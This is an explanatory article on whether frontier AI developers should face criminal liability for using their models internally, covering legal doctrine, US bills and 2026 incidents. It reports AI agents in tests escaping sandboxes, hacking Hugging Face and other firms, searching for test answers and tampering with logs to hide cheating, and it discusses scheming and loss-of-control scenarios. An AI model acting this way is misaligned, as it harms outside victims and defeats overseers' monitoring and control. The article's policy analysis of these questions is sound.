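# Criminal liability for using frontier AI models inside the companies that develop them

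## What internal use is, and what a crime is made of

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI systems, able to write software, answer questions across most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train them sell access to them and also use them on their own projects, sometimes months before any customer can. So far, the laws written for these models mainly impose civil duties, requiring companies to write and publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A newer question is whether a company, or a person inside it, should ever be prosecuted for using a model internally.

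### The basic terms

In most US bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach that number in about twelve days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, mistakenly expands the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as operations per second. In a statute, that mistake would make the threshold measure computing speed instead of the total computation used in training. EU thresholds are lower, and the EU can also designate smaller models that it considers risky.

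The developer is the company that trained the model or began training it. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer in any way, so a trial for a single customer counts as release, just as a public app does. Internal use means the developer runs the model for real work without giving anyone outside the company access to it.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal use "internal deployment" and define it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use almost the same words. Kwon and Casper add that internal use begins when the system is performing tasks and producing value, unlike during development, when it exists but is not yet operational.

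Internal use falls between training and evaluation on one side and release on the other. In training, the developer adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its output. In evaluation, the developer runs the model to find out what it can do, and the output matters only as evidence. In internal use, somebody wants the output itself. The stages can overlap. An engineer who gives a half-trained model a real bug, partly to test it and partly because the bug needs fixing, is evaluating the model and using it at the same time. Some models may never be released. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of advanced systems will be used only inside the company, possibly for their entire service life.

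Some uses are also hard to classify as internal use or release. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok, the model built by his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to decide what to show users. The model's work affects those users, but they don't have access to the model in that role. Kwon and Casper count this as an internal application, and it meets the definition above. A drafter who wanted to cover only AI research would have to say so in the text.

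### Three forms, and how much of each

Automated AI research is the kind of internal use that worries most writers. The model designs experiments, analyses the results and writes the code that trains its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside the companies. One internal test used difficult points in real research sessions where someone had to choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

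Employee tools are coding assistants and similar software that staff use all day. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people at length and studied usage data from Claude Code, its coding tool. It concluded that AI was radically changing what software developers do. In an agent pilot, the company tests how far agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction) can get on a bounded project. The Next Web describes a pilot from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents ran a safety research project from start to finish. These forms of use overlap, since a coding assistant that writes training code is also doing AI research.

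The best figures on the scale of internal use come from Anthropic, which filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on November 2, before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. The 90% share is better evidence of scale than the volume figure, because a model can write at length what a person would write briefly, which makes volume a weak measure of useful work.

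The other headline figure is that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic introduced this and other metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the level called "leads", the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. This is the level just below full autonomy, which no measured work reached.

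Anthropic chose the sample and its models did the rating, so the estimate is informative, but a court would want firmer evidence. As reported, both figures cover Claude in general and do not separate models that only staff can run from models that customers can also buy, so they probably overstate internal use in the strict sense.

KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report, says that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic screen blocked about one in 47,000 of those decisions, which comes to over 21,000 blocked actions.

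METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included in the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other developers also use their models this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,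 and draws on non-public information about how each company used them.

Internal use has become the normal way of working, at least at Anthropic, so an offence that simply forbade "use" of a frontier model inside its developer could halt much of the company's engineering as soon as it took effect.

### How internal systems differ from released ones

A model used inside the company may have the same name and core as the version on sale but behave quite differently. Kwon and Casper describe the differences in detail.

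A developer normally trains a released model to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage limits. Internally, companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because the users are employees and refusals get in the way of research. For example, a team studying how a model might assist an attacker needs one that won't refuse.

Internal systems also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. An internal research system may read the company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. Staff with the right access can rewrite its standing instructions, so one employee could give it a harmful goal, out of malice or through a badly written prompt.

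The third difference, constant modification, causes the most trouble for legal drafting. Released products come in versions because customers depend on them staying the same. Internal systems don't have that constraint. A developer can retrain one on new data, connect it to other systems or split it into variants at any time, so Kwon and Casper think internal systems may change faster than released ones and with fewer natural checkpoints. They even doubt that anyone can say where one "system" ends and the next begins. A civil regulator can partly deal with this by asking for periodic updates, but a prosecutor has to identify in the indictment what the defendant ran and when. If a law forbids the use of a particular model and the company has altered the model every day since, the defence will ask whether it is still the same model.

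Kwon and Casper describe a general pattern and acknowledge that outsiders see little of what companies do. Their account does not establish that every developer removes safeguards from every internal model. The 21,000 blocked actions at Anthropic show that at least one company screens its agents while they work.

### The parts of a crime

A crime ordinarily needs a prohibited act, a mental state and a defendant whom the prosecution can name.

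The act must be something a person did, or failed to do when the law required it. Some acts are easy to identify. For example, the cover of Anthropic's registration statement warns that the securities regulator has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and that any representation to the contrary is a criminal offence. Such a representation would consist of specific words made on a specific date. Running a model is harder to divide into acts. It goes on for months, and with 30,000 agents at work it is unclear whether the company commits one act, one a day or 30,000 at once. The text of an offence has to settle that, since the number of acts usually sets the maximum penalty.

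The mental state is what the defendant knew, intended or should have noticed. Suppose a statute barred developers from using a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for internal work without a permit. The word the statute used for the mental state would greatly affect what the prosecutor had to prove.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove | In the permit example |
|---|---|---|
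| Strict liability | The act alone | The company ran the model without a permit, and the model was over the threshold |
| Negligence | The defendant missed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen; criminal law often asks for a gross lapse | Nobody added up the training operations, and any competent team would have |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the relevant facts | A person knew the model was running, knew its size and knew there was no permit |
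| Wilfulness | In most US statutes, awareness that the conduct was unlawful | That person also knew that the law forbade it |

Between negligence and knowledge many codes place recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

Knowledge of the facts is easy to confuse with knowledge of the law. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun had to know that his rifle could fire automatically, but not that the law required him to register it. If a statute requires wilfulness, the defendant must normally also have had some awareness that his conduct was illegal, but how much depends on the statute. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, it was enough that the defendant knew in general that he was acting unlawfully. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case,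 the government had to show that the defendant knew of the specific duty he broke. If a bill says only "wilfully", the courts must decide how much awareness it requires.

According to Europa Press, Anthropic warns in its filing that data on its own pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. An offence that depended on knowing a model had sped up research would be hard to prove for the period before the company recognised the acceleration.

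US federal law generally holds a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A company can be fined but not imprisoned, so legislators who want personal deterrence must make individuals liable, whether the engineer who started the run, the manager who approved it or the executive who set the policy. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot stand trial. If one agent starts another and people only supervise, there may be no human act when the alleged crime occurs. The prosecutor then has to rely on an earlier act, such as giving the first agent its permissions, and prove the state of mind of the person who did it.

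### Civil penalties, and why courts read crimes narrowly

A civil penalty is money that a company owes the state for breaking a rule. A regulator or attorney general usually has to prove only that the breach was more likely than not, and many civil rules ignore the defendant's state of mind. A criminal charge requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison and carries a public condemnation that a civil penalty does not. The accused also has protections that a civil defendant lacks or has in weaker form. For example, an individual can refuse to give evidence against himself, although in the United States a corporation cannot. These differences make a fine of the same amount far harder to obtain through a criminal court, so a legislature that only wants money from a rich company has little reason to make the breach a crime.

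Courts keep close to the wording of criminal statutes, mainly because people should be able to tell in advance what will make them criminals and because the power to create crimes belongs to legislatures. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had arranged to fly a stolen aeroplane between states, and the government charged him under a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles. The statute covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because in everyday speech a vehicle is something that travels on land. US courts call this principle the rule of lenity, and it gives the defendant the benefit of any real doubt that remains about a criminal statute. Judges today tend to apply it only after the usual tools of interpretation have failed. In Europe, Article 7 of the European Convention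 on Human Rights bars courts from extending an offence by analogy.

This matters for AI law because many of its terms can be read broadly or narrowly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A possible reading of a text may be enough to support a regulator's guidance, but it is a weak basis for a conviction. "Extensively", a trigger word for internal use in the California and New York laws, raises the same problem because, as Kwon and Casper point out, neither law defines it.

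### The legal position

No known enacted law makes internal use of a frontier model a crime in itself. This conclusion rests on two comparisons, neither of which was a search for criminal offences. Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and one federal bill, as of January 2026. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026, including SB 53, RAISE and the recently approved Illinois SB 315, and found common duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Both comparisons could have missed an offence in a general criminal code, in a country they did not cover or in a law passed since June. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that has not become law, would punish wilful breach of an emergency order restricting internal use. Older offences may still apply to what a developer does with a model,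 such as breaking into another company's network, but the crime would then be the break-in rather than the internal use itself.

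## Deciding whether a crime should reach internal use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. By the end of September, US senators were arguing over who should be held responsible. Legislators, lawyers and researchers have suggested three main ways for the law to treat models that a developer runs but has not released. The law could cover internal use as well as release. It could cover only release and leave internal use to other laws. Or it could require developers to disclose what they run and let the government order them to stop, without making the use itself a crime. Most of these proposals concern regulation, and very few of their supporters have said whether anyone should be prosecuted.

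### What reached outsiders in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began while OpenAI (2026) was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their maximum capability. The test machines were supposed to have no open internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the service that supplied the machines with software packages. They used it to get online and searched other companies' servers for the answers to the test.

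OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. On the way, they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from five days in July and that the agents had reached five customer datasets. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

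Agents running on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, including the main break-in. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out the same month (Fortune, 2026). Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They too were running in OpenAI's own test environment, so customer access to Sol played no part.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection live. In the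 most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Three Claude models were involved: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release. The other two are Anthropic products, though here they ran without the safeguards that customers get. The earliest incidents date from April, so applying a release-based rule would require checking whether each model was already on sale at the time of each run. If a statute treats any outsider's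 access as release, giving a model to a testing partner such as Irregular might also count.

The other known incidents are smaller or less well documented. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. The report also says that Anthropic has disclosed a fourth case and that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked other companies. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents also visited Securities and Exchange Commission websites and used Census Bureau data, but reached only public information. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude, failed hacking attempts, one on a US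 Education Department site and one on Canada's national library and archives. It is unclear who was behind some of the wider activity that Cable, Chiu and colleagues traced.

All the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins whose circumstances are known happened during testing, not while a model was doing ordinary work for its developer. An offence confined to internal use would not have covered them, and one wide enough to do so would apply to safety testing. People who cite Hugging Face as the reason to criminalise internal use have to say whether they want the offence to cover safety testing too.

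### The argument for covering internal use

Stix and colleagues, writing for the evaluation company Apollo Research, base their argument on two scenarios. In one, a company loses control of its AI. It uses a model to do AI research or to replace its own safety researchers, without knowing that the model is "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This work gives the model access to code, computing power and the training of later models. Nobody notices the scheming because the people who might have caught it have handed over much of the checking to AI.

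In the other scenario, the AI does what the company wants. Automated research speeds up so much that one company gains capabilities far beyond anyone else's, and no outsider can see it. Stix and colleagues argue that this could let a company accumulate unchecked power and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. A rule that begins at release would not apply in either scenario, since both can happen without the model being released to customers.

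The events of 2026 support part of the loss-of-control scenario. According to Painter's testimony, the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. The alert that led to the full investigation came on July 19. So agents can work inside a developer's systems for weeks before anyone understands what they are doing. The events give much less support to the claim about long-term hidden goals. OpenAI described its models as fixed on a narrow testing goal, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. No known incident resembles the seizure of power.

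Both scenarios are also hard to cover in a criminal statute. In the loss-of-control scenario, the company acts unknowingly, so an offence that required knowledge would not cover the case it was written for. A legislature would have to punish negligence, or something earlier and easier to identify, such as using a model without testing it first. In the power scenario, the harm builds up through thousands of lawful business decisions, and it is hard to say which would be the crime.

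Supporters also argue that if legal duties begin at release, a developer can avoid them by not releasing. Stix and colleagues expect companies to scale back release anyway for competitive advantage, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more as a secret than as a product. They note that other experts have called internal use a potential legal loophole. The logic is sound, but nobody has shown that developers already withhold models to avoid legal duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models they did not intend to release, but research prototypes would exist under any rule, and a company that holds back its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. The incentive would grow if release became much more burdensome while internal use remained free of legal duties.

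The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, took this side in October. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. This is a position on regulation and does not require a crime. Neither do the recommendations of Stix and colleagues, who want companies to test for scheming before internal use, limit which staff can use a model, have a board oversee internal deployment, and prepare confidential documents that selected government agencies can read. They say that their focus on companies reflects the scope of their work, not a view on where intervention would be best.

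Those who do discuss criminal liability start from a gap in existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the reports on the summer's events at OpenAI would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a prosecutor under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI asked for the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not turn to a charge under the current statute.

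Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that only the first company could plausibly say it did not know its agents might do this. Several earlier incidents are good evidence of recklessness. They are weaker evidence of knowledge, since a manager can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that they are in Hugging Face's systems at a given moment.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap by statute. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes their bill as making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The crime would therefore require a hack, so a developer whose internal models never touched anyone else's systems would face little risk of liability under the bill. Hawley's support for regulation puts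 him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. On the known facts, the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these.

### The argument for stopping at release

The closest thing in Congress to a release-only rule is a draft that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The reported terms include no power over internal use, but they do include a duty to design products with the goal of preventing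 catastrophic risks, which might affect what a developer does before release. The senators had published no text, and none of them is on record as saying that internal use should be free of control.

One argument for limiting the crime to public release is that the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, and some users will try to misuse it. Internal users are employees, whom the company can identify, restrict and dismiss. Anyone can also check the date of a public release, while outsiders may never learn of internal use.

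The obvious objection to a release-only rule is that Hugging Face and most of the other victims were attacked even though they were not OpenAI's customers in this test. Defenders of the rule can answer that other law already covers harm to outsiders. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, asking for an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Liu also reports Ohm's view that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may apply, though Ohm expects confusing case law and would prefer a clear statute. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, which shows a limit of relying on private claims, since a victim may want to keep working with the developer.

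The argument that criminal liability would discourage safety testing is stronger. A company that wants to know whether its model can break into a bank has to let it try to break into something, usually with the safeguards off. Tests of this kind went wrong this year. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. If those records could have led to charges, its lawyers might have opposed restarting the tests, or advised against looking for such records at all. The two organisations that had not noticed anything would then have remained unaware.

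Supporters of coverage can partly answer this. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki and RubyGems incidents until outside researchers uncovered them, even though no law at that time made internal use a crime, so companies may stay silent even without the threat of prosecution. A drafter could also exempt testing in a properly isolated environment and treat prompt disclosure as a reason not to prosecute. But OpenAI and Anthropic both believed their environments were isolated. The exemption would protect hardly anyone unless it covered honest mistakes about isolation, and a careless company would claim to have made one.

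Speakers often conflate the fear that an offence would drive the work abroad with the separate fear that it would hand the lead to China. A developer might run its models on servers in another country to escape a US offence. Congress can write a statute that applies to US companies overseas, although collecting evidence there is harder, and no one at the Senate hearing is reported to have named a developer that had threatened to move. Senator Gary Peters warned that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China accepted no similar limits, and Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government so restrictive of the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point is plausible for public harm, but less relevant to whether China would restrain a research model that was giving it an advantage.

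Lawyers often describe criminal law as a last resort, for use when lesser measures have failed, and on this issue lesser measures have hardly been tried. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which according to Newsroom America means more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report what its agents did. Before creating a crime, legislators could lower that threshold or make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would do, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

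The last-resort principle assumes that a society can wait for milder tools to fail before using a stronger one. Anyone who takes the loss-of-control scenario seriously will reject that assumption, because the first failure might be irreversible. The principle works well for ordinary break-ins, which companies can investigate and repair.

Opposition to AI liability in general is easier to find than opposition to this particular crime. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two earlier Hawley bills, one of which would let consumers sue over harmful AI products, would set back American AI and the economy. That argument, though made about other bills, would presumably apply more strongly to prison sentences.

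Montana has gone furthest in protecting private computing by statute. Its 2025 "right to compute" law allows government to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A blanket state ban on running models above a certain size would have difficulty passing that test, but an offence limited to models shown to be gravely dangerous would have a better chance.

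The law is a weaker obstacle to criminal liability than its name suggests, though. It cannot bind Congress, whose valid statutes override state law, and a later Montana legislature can amend it or make an exception to it. The state could also argue, circularly, that once a new offence makes a use unlawful, the law's protection for "lawful purposes" no longer covers that use. The law may matter most as a model for other legislatures, or for a federal law that did override state offences.

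### The argument for disclosure and orders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set out the fullest version of the third answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work within the company with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole.

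Several of these proposals apply directly to internal use. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes passages in which Amodei asks for a new risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. Under a defined administrative process, the government could block training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, in addition to regulation. That liability would be civil, and none of these proposals would make internal use a crime.

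The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is built around government orders. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), it would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to a report that Lieu's office also carries. Under the FRONTIER Act, which makes wilful breach a crime, using a model internally is lawful until an official says otherwise, so anyone who then continues does so after the company has been warned.

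This approach avoids several of the problems above. Nobody has to decide in advance which uses of a developer's many agents are crimes. Testing can continue unless an official has a reason to stop it. A company can report a mistake without confessing to a crime. The approach also suits a field where models change every week, because an order can describe the system as it is when the order is issued.

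A power to issue orders, however, depends on an official knowing enough in time. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the 8th, had working Hugging Face credentials on the 10th and were running commands on its servers on the 11th. OpenAI's own security alert came eight days later. No department could have issued an order in that time. OpenAI found afterwards that its existing monitoring system, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For fast accidents, a duty to run such monitoring would do more good than a power to issue orders or criminal liability. Orders suit slower dangers, such as a company planning to hand most of its AI research to a model it has barely tested.

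Opponents also object that officials would make political or arbitrary decisions under scientific uncertainty. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concedes that contested judgments seem unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. Lifland still supports the power, arguing that the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The AI Futures Project would go further than Amodei: it wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal.

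Money penalties may also fail to deter some companies. A company that defied an order for a year would owe $7.3 billion if the penalty were $20 million a day. That would deter most firms, but one that expected to gain a decisive lead might treat it as a cost of doing business, and its executives might worry even less about a penalty paid with shareholders' money. This is the best reason for making it a crime to defy an order, and it does not require making internal use itself a crime.

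### What a fourteen-day wait costs

All three answers depend partly on how much a developer loses by leaving a new model idle. Amodei's essay, published on November 30, included a small experiment in which Anthropic will not use each model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

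The essay is days old, so there are no results. The available numbers are forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

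The longer wait in the table is based on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes six more generations of Claude before the critical level of capability, which would make the total wait 84 days.

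A legislator can infer from the pledge that at least one leading developer thinks it can bear a two-week restriction on the most valuable internal use, even while its rivals accept none. A law binding all US developers should weaken each one's competitive position less, because none would fall behind the others. But under the pledge, staff can keep using the previous model for the same research, so the developer gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks. The pledge also doesn't restrict other internal uses, including safety work. It is therefore poor evidence of how much developers would lose under a general ban on internal use, or even a 90-day wait.

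OpenAI's experience after the break-in suggests that a stricter stop would be more expensive and disruptive. It paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI reported significant cost and delays to frontier research but gave no figure.

### The factual questions between them

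Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk justifies a prison sentence. Much of it is about facts that nobody outside the developers can yet establish:

- How often does ordinary internal use affect outsiders? Anthropic's six bad runs come to about one in 23,500, but those were hacking tests with safeguards off. A similar review of coding and research work would say much more. If it found almost nothing, the case for going beyond disclosure would weaken considerably.
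- Do developers keep strong models inside because of release rules? One would have to compare how long models stay internal before and after such rules take effect. A growing gap that companies could not explain by safety work or commercial plans would count heavily against stopping at release.
- Would the threat of prosecution reduce testing and disclosure? Anthropic's voluntary review suggests that there is something to lose. OpenAI's silence about the May incidents suggests that there may be less to lose than companies claim.
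- Can officials learn of a danger early enough for an order to matter? That depends on whether the danger builds up over months, as in automated research, or over three days, as in July.
- Would companies obey an order that carried only a fine? No US developer has yet faced an order of the kind that the Lieu–Moran bill describes, so there is no record to go on.
- How quickly would a restricted developer fall behind, and behind whom? Two weeks at one company will not settle this. A 60- or 90-day wait that applied to every US developer would be a much better test, provided that someone also had reliable information about progress in China.

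## How US bills word the prohibited act

Two state legislatures have voted to ban some internal use of frontier models. California's governor vetoed the first ban in 2024. New York's governor signed the second in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace it, and the replacement doesn't ban internal use. Neither ban would have made internal use a crime, but both show how a legislature can word a ban that applies even if the model is never released. Most later bills have no such ban. They regulate the models a company provides to outsiders and require it to assess and report the risks of the models it keeps internal.

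Whether a bill covers the developer's own engineers often depends on its verb. A ban on "using" a model covers them, but a ban on "deploying" one does so only if the bill defines "deploy" to include internal use. New York has defined the word both ways within a year.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed both houses of the legislature at the end of August 2024. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill barred a developer from using such a model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or compliance with the law if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If that risk existed, the developer also could not make the model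 available for commercial or public use. The ban on use almost certainly meant the developer's own use of the model, because a separate clause covered making it available to others.

The word "exclusively" in the exception made that ban broad. An engineer who tested a half-trained model on a real bug would have had a mixed purpose, so the exception would not have applied. The exception also covered only training and evaluating the model in question, so a developer that ran one model to help build the next would have counted as using it.

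The ban was much narrower in the risks it covered. A critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill therefore used criminal law only to classify what the model did, and the developer's own liability was civil.

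SB 1047 prohibited the most dangerous internal use. Even where the risk was reasonable, the developer had to meet several requirements before the first non-exempt use. It had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep detailed test records, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and try to ensure that others could trace the model's actions back to it. Within 30 days of that first use, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

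The drafters also accounted for constant changes to internal models. The ban extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies altered after training and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not have escaped it by connecting the model to a new tool. The fine-tuning clause was drafted less carefully. Read literally, it covered a copy that had received a modest amount of further training only if that training cost more than $10 million. The attorney general could have argued that a cheaply retrained copy was still a covered model in its own right, since its total training exceeded the threshold. That argument might persuade a civil court, but a criminal defendant would ask the court to resolve the ambiguity in their favor.

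The record-keeping rule had a similar gap. Developers had to keep test results for as long as they made the model available for commercial or public use, plus five years. The bill gave no clear period for models that were never released, which are the ones outsiders have the least evidence of their own about.

All the sanctions were civil. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, those caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties required a violation that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and an injunction, a court order to stop. The injunction would probably have been the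 most useful remedy against a company running a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced this with a civil penalty in August 2024, and his office pointed out that no criminal penalties remained. The threat of prosecution had applied to lying about the model, and nobody had proposed prosecuting a company for using it.

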